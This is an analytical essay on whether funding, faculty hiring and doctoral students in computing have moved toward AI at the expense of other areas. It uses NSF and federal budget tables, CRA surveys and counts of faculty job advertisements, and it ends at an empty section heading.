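# How the shift of research money and talent toward AI affects other areas of computing research

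## How computing research is funded and what it means for a field to lose out

Computing research is the study of what computers can do and of how people can build, program, connect, protect and use them. Universities and company laboratories do most of it, and in the United States the federal government pays for about two thirds of the research done at universities. Since the late 2010s, grants, company research budgets, professorships and doctoral students have moved toward artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in older areas, such as operating systems or databases, worry that this shift is taking money and people from their own work. Some may be right, but it is hard to check, because a field can shrink as a fraction of computing while its own budget grows, and because AI's rise has overlapped with cuts to American science that reach well beyond computing.

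### The areas of computing and the border with AI

Researchers divide the subject roughly as follows.

- Theorists study which problems an algorithm can solve, and how much time or memory any solution must take.
- Systems researchers design processors, operating systems, storage, and the software that lets thousands of machines work as one.
- Programming-language researchers design languages and compilers, along with methods for proving that a program does what its author meant.
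- Database researchers work out how to store, index and search large collections of data.
- Networking researchers design the rules and equipment that carry data between machines.
- Security researchers look for ways into computer systems and build defences, cryptography among them.
- Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people use computers and design better ways to do it.
- Researchers in scientific computing write the numerical methods and software that simulate climates, aircraft or molecules.
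- AI researchers build programs for tasks that seem to need intelligence. Most now work on machine learning, where a program draws its behaviour from data instead of from rules that someone wrote by hand.

The boundary between AI and the rest of computing is unclear. Computer vision developed its own conferences and geometric methods, but its main tool is now the neural network, and many counts include it in AI. Robotics also overlaps with AI, though plenty of roboticists work on motors, grippers and control theory. Systems research is even harder to classify. Someone who writes a compiler for machine-learning chips publishes at a systems conference, but the work exists because of AI. Whether systems looks healthy or seems to have lost a researcher depends on where that person is counted. Funders' categories don't resolve the problem, because they overlap too. The US National Science Foundation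 (NSF), a main public funder of academic computing, runs its core computing call through programmes with names like "Algorithmic Foundations" and "Computer Systems Research", according to the copy in Grantable's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a listing on a grant-search site. A database researcher could plausibly apply to more than one of these programmes.

### When AI was short of money

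AI has been through at least two funding collapses, which researchers call AI winters. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) places them in the 1970s and 1980s and draws on the computer scientist James Hendler's account of the later one. Hendler attributes it partly to cuts in US government funding during the 1970s. To explain the cuts, he quotes James Lighthill's 1973 British report, which concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Projects that already had funding continued, so the damage took five to ten years to appear. Hendler also blames AI researchers for disowning expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules and did well in industry, and turning to topics where they had made less progress. The third cause he gives is that AI hardware became cheap enough for almost anyone to own, which upset the balance of power among research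 groups. This is one computer scientist's reading, but the delay he describes matters when dating the effects of a funding cut.

Neural networks, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, were for decades a minority pursuit even within AI. *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved limits on the simplest networks and helped to reduce interest in the approach. Interest revived in the 1980s but faded again, and by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred methods with tidier mathematics. A small group continued, partly with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which began backing a programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a neural network to win a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years much of the field had switched to neural networks. Defenders of today's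 smaller areas reasonably cite this history, since a funder who followed the fashion of 2005 would have denied money to the method that later succeeded. But it also suggests that an idea may need little money to survive, since neural networks did so on a modest budget and a tiny share of research funding.

### Who pays

American universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office inside NSF. Its *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* shows that the federal government provided $2.60 billion of that, or 66%, compared with 55% across all fields of research. Computing is therefore more exposed than the average field to changes in federal funding. Universities contributed $857 million of their own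 money, businesses gave $188 million (under 5%), and nonprofit organisations, including charitable foundations, gave $110 million.

The Department of Defense was the largest federal funder, at $1.15 billion, followed by NSF at $910 million and the health department at $214 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Defence money is more often tied to a military problem, while NSF's open calls allow theorists and programming language designers to propose their own questions.

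Companies matter far more than their 5% share suggests. They spend most of their research money in their own laboratories, which a survey of universities leaves out, and they hire the people universities train. Universities make the longest commitments, since a tenure-track post (a professorship that can become permanent) may tie a department to one area for thirty years.

These accounts can't show which areas of computing are losing out to AI, because they have a single line for all of computer and information sciences, with databases and machine learning counted together. They can be used to compare computing with physics, but comparing areas within computing requires other evidence. NCSES also warns that its fields do not always match universities' departments, so each university has to make its own adjustments. Some research on chips and networks falls under electrical and communications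 engineering, which has a separate line that is larger than computing's.

### From a grant to students and papers

A funding agency issues a call for grant proposals, professors submit them, other researchers review them, and the agency funds some of them. A professor who wins a grant spends much of the money on people, especially doctoral students. The students do a large part of the research and write papers with the professor, and those papers support the professor's next proposal.

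The Computing Research Association, which represents North American departments, surveyed US and Canadian departments that grant doctorates in computing for its *Taulbee Survey 2025*. In the survey's *Graduate Support* chapter, the US departments that answered reported 9,207 research assistants, about 60% of them on external money, chiefly grants. They also reported 7,468 teaching assistants, and universities paid for 99% of those. A doctoral student therefore usually depends on either a supervisor's grant or a teaching job, so a field can lose students when it has fewer grants or fewer undergraduates to teach.

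Doctoral students have also become more expensive. Duraisamy (2026), in *Research Funding @ US Universities*, puts the yearly cost of one doctoral student at the University of Michigan at close to $110,000, up from $70,000 in 2013. This is one professor's figure, and it is well above the median stipend for a computer science research assistant, which is about $27,000 for nine months. Tuition, summer pay and university overheads can account for much of the gap. Grantable lists $600,000 as the smallest award in NSF's core computing call. At the 2013 cost, a grant of that size would fund one student for more than eight years. It now funds between five and six years, or roughly one doctorate, before any equipment costs.

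Areas of computing research differ in how much equipment they need. A theorist needs little, whereas work on systems, networks or security may need clusters, testbeds and staff to run them. Allen and Taufer (2026) make this point in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. They also describe a feedback loop in which departments often treat grants as a sign of research excellence when deciding on promotion, which gives faculty a reason to pursue what funders will pay for over what they think most important. Allen and Taufer base this on their own experience and on reports from other science faculty, and they ask the community to find out how common it is.

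A funding cut affects grants and admissions first, while counts of papers and doctorates can keep rising for years. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* reports that a consistent group of departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16% more than the year before, while their intake of new doctoral students fell by 15%. Most of the graduates had started around 2020, and the smaller intake will not affect degree counts until the early 2030s. Hendler's lag of five to ten years still looks about right.

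### Four meanings of "under-funded"

Researchers who call their area under-funded may mean that it has less money than before, a smaller share of total funding, or fewer people. They may also mean that money is available only to those who present their work as AI. These complaints often occur together, but any of them can be true without the others.

Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on computing and five years later, after a boom in AI, spends $160 million. All the figures below are invented.

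| | Before | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $20m | $70m |
| Databases | $10m | $12m |
| All other areas | $70m | $78m |
| Total | $100m | $160m |
| Databases' share of the total | 10% | 7.5% |
| Cost of one doctoral student for a year | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Students that the database money could support | 125 | 120 |

Funding for database research has risen 20%, to $12 million, but its share of the total has fallen by a quarter. Because students now cost 25% more, the larger sum supports five fewer of them. If $3 million of it comes from calls that ask for a link to AI, researchers who want to work on databases for their own sake have $9 million to compete for, less than before the increase. An agency official and a database professor could therefore disagree about whether the field has grown and both be right, because they are using different measures.

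Crowding out means that growth in one field leaves another with less than it would otherwise have had. The table doesn't establish that this happened, because it doesn't show what database research would have received without the growth in AI. If the agency won its extra $60 million only because legislators were excited about AI, database research may have gained $2 million as a result. If the $60 million was coming anyway, and database research would have kept its tenth of the budget, it received $4 million less than it would have had. Because the same budget is consistent with both cases, a falling share on its own is weak evidence of harm.

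Averages can mislead in a similar way. In the 57 US departments that CRA followed, median research spending from external sources rose by half between 2020 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation. In the last year of that period, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. A researcher in a poorer department could see no growth even as the median rose.

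### Other explanations for the same losses

Suppose that a database group does lose its grant, or its students. AI is one possible cause among several.

The federal government has been cutting science in general. The White House's proposal for 2026, set out in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, would have cut the computing directorate by 65%, biology by 71.5% and engineering by 75%. Congress rejected those cuts, and CASC's *Joint Society Thank You to Appropriators Jan 2026* (2026), a letter from scientific societies, welcomed a bill that held NSF's research money near its 2025 level. But NSF had already made about 20% fewer new awards in fiscal 2025 on steady total funding, Allen and Taufer report, and the success rate of proposals had dropped from 26% to 19%. They take this as a sign that money is going to fewer and larger projects, though paying for whole grants up front, instead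 of year by year, would produce the same pattern. In September 2026, with the next fiscal year almost over, NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). The National Institutes of Health awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office, according to an analysis reported in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026). Competition from machine learning within computer science does not explain the losses in biomedical research, so anyone who blames AI for a loss in computing since 2025 has to show that it is larger than the losses in other sciences.

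Computing departments are also losing students. Enrolment in US computing programmes fell at every level in autumn 2025, by as much as 14.0% among graduate students, while total enrolment in higher education rose by 1.0%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*. In the departments that CRA tracks, the number of master's students in computer science dropped by roughly a quarter in one year, which immediately reduced fee income. Having fewer students also means fewer teaching assistants and a weaker case for hiring professors. These losses affect a department whatever its researchers work on. AI could still be an indirect cause, if school-leavers doubt that programming jobs will last, but that is a different mechanism from a shift in research money.

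The 15% fall in new computer science doctoral students more likely reflects a shortage of money, places or visas than a shortage of applicants. Between 2022 and 2025, international applications to computing doctorates rose by 88% and domestic applications by 44%. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined in Science, Engineering* (2026) records a 9.9% fall in new full-time doctoral students across science, engineering and health. That leaves perhaps five percentage points of the computer science fall for causes specific to computing, and visas might explain some of those, since 64% of new computer science doctoral students come from abroad.

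Relabelling distorts the evidence in another way. A researcher who has studied query processing for twenty years can describe the next project as data management for AI and change little else. Funding records then show one more grant for AI and one fewer for databases, even though the database work continues. Researchers have an incentive to do this. *NSF Budget Dodges 57 Percent Cut*, a post by Granted, a company that sells help with proposals, advises applicants that tying fundamental science to priorities such as AI may help their chances. It is unclear from such advice how many people follow it, or how much they then change their research to fit the new description. If they change it substantially, the AI label becomes accurate and the database field has lost the work.

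Finally, AI may be where the best problems are. Researchers move toward methods that work, as they did after 2012, and a funder who follows them is not necessarily making a mistake. On this view, giving databases a smaller share of funding is good judgement. But even if AI is the most fruitful area of computing on average, the next million dollars could achieve more elsewhere if thousands of people are already working on the same few AI questions and a neglected area has good proposals it lacks the money to pursue.

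## Government budgets

University accounts put all computing research on a single line, but US agencies also report their spending on it each year under 12 headings, called program component areas, one of which is AI. The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026. It gives the money agencies had in 2024, an estimate for 2025, and the president's request for 2026. Congress had already turned down many of the proposed 2026 cuts by then, so the request is good evidence of what the administration wanted to protect, but not of what agencies spent.

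### The request for 2026

NSF's figures, in millions of dollars, are these.

| NSF heading | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 | −25% |
| Large-scale data | 201.5 | 218.3 | 97.7 | −52% |
| Supercomputers and their applications | 235.3 | 206.6 | 40.3 | −83% |
| Research towards more powerful computers | 180.2 | 154.4 | 31.6 | −82% |
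| Networks | 170.4 | 197.8 | 52.2 | −69% |
| Security and privacy | 121.1 | 109.9 | 32.2 | −73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 98.3 | 78.4 | 30.5 | −69% |
| Software quality | 69.9 | 66.1 | 22.8 | −67% |
| Four other headings | 388.0 | 381.0 | 117.1 | −70% |
| Total | 2,014.7 | 1,961.9 | 836.4 | −58% |
| AI share | 27% | 28% | 49% | |

The request cuts AI funding by a quarter, but AI's share nearly doubles because funding for everything else combined falls by 71%. Large-scale data, the heading closest to database research, takes the next-smallest percentage cut after AI, at more than half. Theory and programming-language research have no headings of their own, so the table does not show how the request would have affected them.

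Excluding one-off supplementary money, AI funding grew by about 6% between 2024 and 2025, while funding for the other headings shrank by about 3%. The unadjusted figures show very little change because the 2024 column includes $30.8 million in supplementary money for AI and $13.3 million for the other headings. This modest shift came before the administration's proposed cuts.

The Council gives two explanations for the falling totals: agencies tend to spend more on priority areas than they first request, because they receive good proposals and fund them, and agencies are also looking for savings. The first explanation can account for only part of the 58% fall. NSF planned to spend $1,766 million on computing research in 2024, according to the NSF tables that accompanied the 2026 request, and the later count of actual spending is only 14% higher.

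Other agencies made quite different choices, as the same federal tables show.

| Agency | AI, 2024 actual to 2026 request | All other computing research |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | −25% | −71% |
| National Institutes of Health | −41% | −41% |
| Energy Department, civilian offices | +7% | −13% |
| DARPA | −25% | +30% |
| Rest of the Defense Department | −5% | −36% |
| All reporting agencies | −18% | −33% |

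The clear exception is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky technology with military uses. Its AI funding falls from $322 million to $242 million, and its AI share drops from 25% to 16%. Meanwhile, its electronics funding rises from $677 million to just over $1 billion. Some of that increase may support AI indirectly, since better chips help AI too, but DARPA does not report any of it as AI.

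At the National Institutes of Health, funding for AI and for everything else falls by the same percentage, which looks more like a general cut than a judgement about AI. The Energy Department's supercomputer funding falls only slightly, from $755 million to $745 million, while its security research funding is halved. Its 7% rise in AI funding depends on the starting year, and becomes a 22% fall when measured from the 2025 estimate. Two of these funders combine a deep overall cut with protection for AI. NSF loses 58% of its computing research money, and the Defense Department outside DARPA loses 32%. Of the two, NSF is the one academic computer scientists depend on to fund research of their own choosing.

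### AI money under other headings

Agencies could report a project that uses machine learning to detect intrusions under either security or AI. They have to choose one heading, but in a separate table they estimate how much of the money under each of the 11 non-AI headings also supports AI. That money is already in the budget totals, so adding it to the AI line raises AI's share but not the total.

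The addition is large for NSF, at $275 million in 2024, $341 million in 2025 and $105 million in the 2026 request. On this broader count, AI's share rises from 41% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 62% in the 2026 request. The broader count also changes the comparison between 2024 and 2025, with AI rising 8%, from $825 million to $890 million, and computing research with no AI in it falling 10%, from $1,190 million to $1,072 million.

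NSF's security funding fell from $121.1 million to $109.9 million in that year, while the AI portion rose from $35 million to $44 million. Non-AI security funding therefore fell from $86.1 million to $65.9 million, a 23% drop that the main table doesn't show. Non-AI funding also fell by about 20% for human-computer interaction and 24% for research towards more powerful computers, but it grew by 16% for networks and 8% for large-scale data.

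These subtractions are the best sign in the federal tables that AI was displacing other computing research at NSF before the cuts, but they are weak evidence. The 2025 figures are estimates, and someone at the agency decides what fraction of a security grant supports AI. The same pattern would appear if officials or applicants became quicker to claim a link with AI while the research stayed the same.

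On the broader count, which includes AI reported under other headings, AI has 36% of federal computing research in both the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request, because AI funding and the total both fall by a third. On the narrow count, which excludes that work, AI's share rises from 20% to 23%. Whether the administration favoured AI across the government therefore depends on which count is used. Much of the difference comes from the National Institutes of Health, which attributes to AI more than half a billion dollars of its large-scale data money in both 2024 and 2025, and which would have cut everything at about the same rate under the request.

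### The computing directorate's own accounts

NSF also reports AI spending by directorate. Each directorate runs a group of sciences, and the one for computing is Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). The AI line in the table below, in millions of dollars, comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 request. The table again compares 2024 with the 2026 request, but its 2024 figures come from NSF's spending plan rather than the later count of actual spending.

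| CISE | 2024 plan | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 342.2 | 284.5 | −17% |
| Everything else | 647.2 | 61.7 | −90% |
| Total | 989.4 | 346.3 | −65% |
| AI share | 35% | 82% | |

The table leaves $62 million outside AI for all the academic research on operating systems, algorithms, compilers, databases and networks that CISE supports, and for the shared computers it runs, but the $285 million for AI may include some of this work. NSF warns that its AI figure may overlap with other topics. Some overlap is certain, because the amounts that CISE assigns to AI, wireless, quantum, manufacturing, microelectronics and biotechnology in the 2026 request add up to about $362 million, or $15 million more than the directorate's whole budget. NSF's description of AI also includes networking built around AI, software engineering for AI programs, and chips that run them efficiently. A systems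 researcher could therefore receive some of the $285 million, but only for a project with AI in it, which is one of the complaints that people in these fields make.

The 82% for CISE and the 49% for NSF in the federal tables differ mainly because CISE is only one part of NSF. The federal tables count computing research anywhere in NSF. They include CISE's entire budget, but in the 2026 request it makes up only 42% of NSF's computing research total, and the rest comes from directorates such as engineering and biology. The counting rules also differ. The federal tables assign each dollar to one heading, then estimate how much of the spending under the non-AI headings involves AI. NSF's own AI total includes whatever its directorates identify as AI, including education projects that the federal computing count leaves out.

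Outside CISE, the 2026 request would have raised AI spending while cutting spending on the surrounding sciences. AI funding in the biology directorate would have risen from $20 million to $50 million while the directorate's total budget fell by 71.5%, raising AI's share from under 3% to 22%. In engineering, AI's share would have risen from 11% to 45%. The mathematics and physics directorate had $218 million for computing research in the 2024 plan, about a third of it for AI. The 2026 request included $90.07 million for computing research, all of it for AI, which would have left nothing in that category for other computational work in physics, chemistry or mathematics.

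NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) shows the agency's AI total rising 52% between the 2024 and 2025 plans, from $636 million to $965 million, although its overall budget did not grow. For the same year, the federal tables show NSF's AI spending flat on the narrow count and up 8% on the broad one. Quantum research also rises 59% in NSF's plans. Moving that much money in a single year would have required large cuts elsewhere, but CISE's total fell by only 6%. A wider definition of AI, or more generous labelling, probably explains a good part of the increase. The 2027 document describes its AI theme as including "machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", which is broad enough to cover many kinds of project.

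### What Congress paid for

For 2026, the House appropriations committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion, both well above the $3.9 billion requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Neither committee set an amount for computing. The final law gave NSF about $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4%, and kept its main research account level, according to Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*. Most of the cut fell on science education programmes.

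Congress also ruled out anything like the 65% cut. It told NSF to "equitably distribute funding to support all basic research directorates" and barred it from cutting any of them by more than 5% from the 2024 level, as quoted in the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences. For CISE, 5% below 2024 would be about $940 million, slightly more than the $933 million in its 2025 plan.

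The rule limits how much money directorates can lose to one another, but it doesn't protect databases or theory within CISE. NSF could meet the 5% limit and still move $100 million within CISE from another part of computing to AI. An appropriation also doesn't guarantee a grant, because NSF still has to make the awards.

### What NSF awarded

In fiscal 2025, as Allen and Taufer's figures showed, NSF made about a fifth fewer new grants even though its funding was steady. The number fell much further in 2026. The figure computer scientists see most often is 474 new CISE awards by 5 July 2026, against an average of 838 by the same point in the years 2021 to 2024. The fiscal year still had nearly three months to run. Agarwal (2026) took the figure from Grant Witness, a project that tracks disruptions to federal grants, for *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*,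 an article for the Association of American Universities. Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026) gives the same numbers but dates them to 19 August. That date is almost certainly wrong, since the four-year average would have grown during the intervening six weeks, the busiest of the year.

Grant Witness builds its data from two government sources that do not fully agree. The more up-to-date source reports the money for each award only by fiscal year. Ross (2026), in *Usdates to NSF Funding Curves*, explains that Grant Witness had been guessing the dates of some payments and had to change its method in May. The problem involves further payments on existing awards, so it should affect dollar totals more than counts of new grants.

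CISE awards fell 43%. For NSF as a whole, over the same months, Agarwal gives 2,179 awards against an average of 5,865, a drop of 63%. Awards in mathematics and physics fell 59%, those in the social sciences 89% and those in science education 91%. Computing awards fell less than those in most other fields, so computing's share of all NSF awards rose from 14% to 22%.

AI may be the reason, but the award counts can't confirm this because they don't separate AI from CISE's other awards. Suppose AI normally made up 35% of CISE's awards, the same as its share of planned spending in 2024. If AI lost no awards in 2026, awards in all other areas of computing combined fell by two thirds, from about 545 to 181. If every area lost the same proportion, each lost 43% of its awards. A list of the 474 awards by subject would be better evidence on whether AI crowded out other areas in 2026 than any of the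 budget documents.

By September NSF had made up some of the ground, but Zhang (2026), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, found that it had still issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years, with astronomy grants down by half. One explanation, reported in August in Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026), is that the agency was holding back $1 billion of its budget for a special White House project. That is more than CISE receives in a year. If the project is mainly AI, it would be the largest diversion to AI so far of money that Congress had voted for general science. Otherwise, AI research shares the loss with other fields.

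### One call for eleven programmes

Computer scientists now apply to NSF's core computing programmes through a single call, Future Computing Research (Future CoRe). Grants.gov's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* (2026), the federal government's notice of the call, lists separate programmes for areas including algorithms, communications, computer systems, computing education and systems that control physical equipment. Granted puts the anticipated funding at $280 million for 400 to 600 awards across 11 programmes. Granted has a commercial interest in making the call sound important, but the sum is plausible, at about 30% of CISE's 2025 budget.

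A single call has practical advantages, especially for work that crosses two areas, though it also makes the division of money harder to follow. Applicants can see that $280 million is available, but not how much will go to algorithms and how much to machine learning. Officials could change the balance from year to year without announcing it, and outsiders would have to reconstruct the change from the awards. In NSF (2026), a new-year letter to researchers, CISE's leaders promised "transformational investments" in AI, quantum information science and biotechnology.

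### Fellowships for doctoral students

Grants pay for students through their supervisors, but NSF also gives fellowships directly to students, who can take them to a department of their choice. In 2026 it awarded a record 2,599, Agarwal reports, up from 1,500 in 2025 and just above the previous record of 2,554 in 2023. AI and quantum science did especially well, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*.

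Whether other fields lost fellowships depends on the comparison year. The 2026 class had 1,099 more fellowships than the 2025 class, so AI could gain many while other fields also gained. But it had only 45 more than the 2023 class. If AI and quantum science together gained more than 45 fellowships since 2023, the remaining fields must have fewer than they did then, even though the 2026 class is the largest on record.

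The fellowship class may shrink. NSF's request for 2027 would cut the fellowship budget from $433 million in the 2025 plan to $247 million, and the agency says it will look for companies to share the cost. These companies would presumably prefer students in the subjects they hire for, and AI would be a high priority for most of them.

### The request for 2027 and the Genesis Mission

For 2027 the administration has again asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. NSF requests $346.27 million for CISE and $655.23 million for AI across the agency, the same amounts as in its 2026 request. In the 2026 request, NSF reported the AI amount as a 3% increase over the 2024 plan. In the 2027 request, it reports the same amount as a 32% cut from the 2025 plan.

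Under the requested budget, NSF estimates that it would make 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 in its plan for 2025, and that the success rate would fall from 19% to 8%. Research grants would be somewhat larger, averaging $219,000 a year instead of $192,000. The number of graduate students supported by NSF would drop from about 40,200 to 13,000. At that level, any plausible split between AI and the rest of computing would mean cuts for both, even if AI's share grew.

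The Energy Department, the other large source of money for scientific computing, has shifted its plans more decisively towards AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In March 2026 the department opened a $293 million call for proposals under the mission. Allen and Taufer note that researchers had about six weeks to prepare the first stage. NSF, which is also part of the mission, plans to pay for laboratories that run experiments automatically and for very large datasets that AI systems can learn from.

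Work of this kind need not displace other computing, because it requires data systems, networks and numerical software, and connecting a simulation to a neural network is still scientific computing. But the call's purpose is AI for science, so a specialist in solving equations on supercomputers has a better chance of getting funded if the project includes AI.

The Energy Department's 2027 request would cut the Office of Science, which supports most of the department's basic research, by 13%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The office's budget would fall from roughly $8.4 billion to $7.3 billion. According to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, that smaller budget would include a new office for AI and quantum research and $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. If all the supercomputer money were new spending,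 funding for the rest of the Office of Science's work would have to shrink by about 27%. The actual cut would be smaller, because the office buys supercomputers in most years and some of the $1.2 billion would replace purchases it was going to make anyway. Even so, AI spending would grow, and other research would lose more than it otherwise would. Congress has not yet shown whether it will treat this request as it treated the last one.

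### Which departments the money reaches

CRA's survey gives some idea of how evenly money is spread among universities, which federal budgets do not show. In a single year, funding at the 90th percentile of the departments surveyed rose by $17 million, or 60%, while funding in the bottom quarter barely changed.

With 57 departments, though, the 90th percentile depends on roughly the sixth-largest spender, so one or two very large awards could change it substantially. The figures also don't identify the subject of the research, so they can't show that the extra $17 million went to AI. A new computing centre or a defence contract could also explain the increase.

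Allen and Taufer studied a larger group of institutions, 146 universities in the top category for research activity, and separated those in states that historically receive little NSF money. The median university in those states spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. The gap predates the AI boom, but the boom could widen it because large AI projects need equipment, technical staff and partners, and a six-week deadline favors universities that already have them. A theorist at a poorer university may find too few suitable funding calls, even if no AI researcher there has received the money.

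### Whether AI caused the cuts

NSF's budget shows little sign that the administration cut other sciences to pay for AI. The 2026 request would have cut $5.16 billion from the agency and added $19.6 million to its AI spending compared with the 2024 plan, or less than half a cent for every dollar cut. The Congressional Research Service describes the request as an apparent shift of research money from civilian agencies to the military. According to its report *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, defence research would have gained $21 billion, more than 30 times what NSF planned to spend on AI, but would have fallen without supplementary money.

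The cuts therefore had another cause, and they left AI funding mostly intact. But protecting one part of a shrinking budget deepens the cuts to the rest, and the CISE figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If CISE had spread its proposed 65% cut evenly, its AI work would have received $120 million instead of $285 million, and everything else would have received $227 million instead of $62 million. Protecting AI therefore accounts for $165 million, or about 28%, of the $585 million that the rest of CISE stood to lose, and the general cut accounts for the other 72%. The same calculation for NSF's row in the federal tables puts the share due to protecting AI at 18%.

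The American request cut CISE by 65% and engineering by 75%, and CISE's connection with AI may be why its cut was smaller. A 75% cut would have left CISE with $99 million less. On these figures, though, the smaller cut did not make up for what the rest of computing lost through the protection of AI. A 75% cut spread evenly across CISE would have left the rest of computing $162 million, well over twice what the request gave it. These calculations are rough because NSF's labels overlap, and they describe a budget that Congress rejected. They do suggest that the request's general cuts would have done several times as much damage to other computing research as its preference for AI.

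UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most of Britain's public research money, plans to spend about £1.6 billion on AI over the four years from April 2026. Early in 2026, one of its councils told astronomers and particle physicists to prepare for grant budgets around 30% lower. Many of them saw the two decisions as connected. The council attributed the expected cuts to energy prices, inflation and the cost of subscriptions to international laboratories such as CERN, all of which it would have faced even without an AI programme. The decisions are still connected, because UK Research and Innovation could have used some of its AI money to cover those costs but chose not to.

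South Korea's government proposed to raise research spending by about a fifth in 2026 and to roughly double the AI part, to 2.3 trillion won. The total would rise by several times the increase for AI, so AI's share could grow without taking money from other fields. Basic research would also grow, though more slowly. Some of the overall increase made up for a deep cut to Korean research in 2024, so other fields were partly recovering what they had lost.

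## Job advertisements and department surveys

Advertisements for tenure-track posts show where departments are making their longest commitments, and unlike university accounts, they can be sorted by area. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted these advertisements every year since the hiring season for posts starting in 2015. CRA's surveys provide information that the advertisements don't, including how many professors departments have and how many searches succeed.

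### Counting the advertisements

American departments mostly advertise in the autumn for posts that start the following year. Wills collects the tenure-track advertisements published by about mid-November, notes how many posts each one offers and which topics it mentions, and sorts the topics into 16 areas. One area combines AI, data mining and machine learning. Security, databases, data science and software engineering each have their own area, while systems and networking share one. Wills has used the same method throughout, so his counts are easier to compare over time than figures based on NSF's changing definitions of AI.

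The November cut-off misses institutions that advertise later. For posts starting in 2019, 408 institutions had advertised by mid-November and 460 by the end of December. This matters most when departments are hesitating to hire. During the pandemic the early count for 2021 fell sharply, and CRA's *Updated Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs* (2021) extended the count to the end of December to show whether departments had delayed or dropped their searches. Departments can evidently stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

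In the first count, Wills found that departments were investing most in big data, security, and systems and networking. "Big data" probably included some work that later counts put under AI. Systems and networking has since declined, and its share of posts for 2024 was the lowest in five years.

### A larger share of fewer posts

In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2022) counted close to 1,000 posts starting in 2023 at 437 institutions, the most he had recorded. In the next edition he counted 865 posts, and AI's share had risen from 18% to 21%. By 2026 it was 29%, the highest in any year of the study. The 2026 totals below come from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the recruitment site Academic Jobs.

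| Posts starting in | Institutions | All posts | AI share | AI posts | All other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | about 1,000 | 18% | about 180 | about 820 |
| 2024 | 423 | 865 | 21% | about 182 | about 683 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | about 171 | about 417 |

The figures in the last two columns are the totals multiplied by rounded percentages, so they could be wrong by a few posts. Even so, AI's share rose because the number of AI posts fell by only about 6% between 2024 and 2026, while posts in all other areas combined fell by 39%.

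Academic Jobs is a weak source. It reports that nearly half of the 2026 posts were in "AI-related fields", but it reaches that total only by adding security's 21% to AI's 29%. Its AI figure does agree with CRA's notice of the Wills count. That notice also puts the fall in posts since 2024 at 33%, compared with 32% in the table. The choice of starting year makes a bigger difference than this one-point gap. The decline looks steeper from 2023, which was a record year, than from 2024, which was about average for the decade.

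Security declined less than most areas. Its posts fell from about 156 to 123, but its share rose from 18% to 21%. The 14 areas other than security and AI fell from about 528 posts to 294, a loss of 44%. In 2024, software engineering's share of posts was also at a five-year low. Since the total was falling too, both software engineering and systems must have had fewer posts that year than the year before. Human-computer interaction gained considerably in the same season, so not every area outside AI was declining.

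A preference for AI accounts for roughly 18% of the 266 posts that other areas lost after 2024, by the same method used above for NSF's budget. If AI posts had fallen at the same 32% rate as the total, there would have been about 124 of them in 2026 instead of 171, a difference of 47. The general contraction accounts for the remaining 82% of the loss. Even the 18% may be too high, because universities might not have offered all 47 posts in other areas. Some may have existed only because a dean or donor wanted AI.

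The results here also depend on how AI is defined. For 2024, Wills combined AI with data science and databases and found that together they had 34% of posts, a ten-year high. Data science and databases therefore had about 13% between them. That share could be a good sign for database researchers, but "data science" may often mean machine learning.

The shares also differed by type of institution. AI had the largest share of posts at universities that award doctorates, especially private ones, while security led at colleges whose highest degree is a bachelor's or master's. Because most computing research happens at doctoral universities, AI's share of new research posts is probably higher than its share of all posts. Some of the security posts involve more teaching and less research.

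### From an advertisement to a hire

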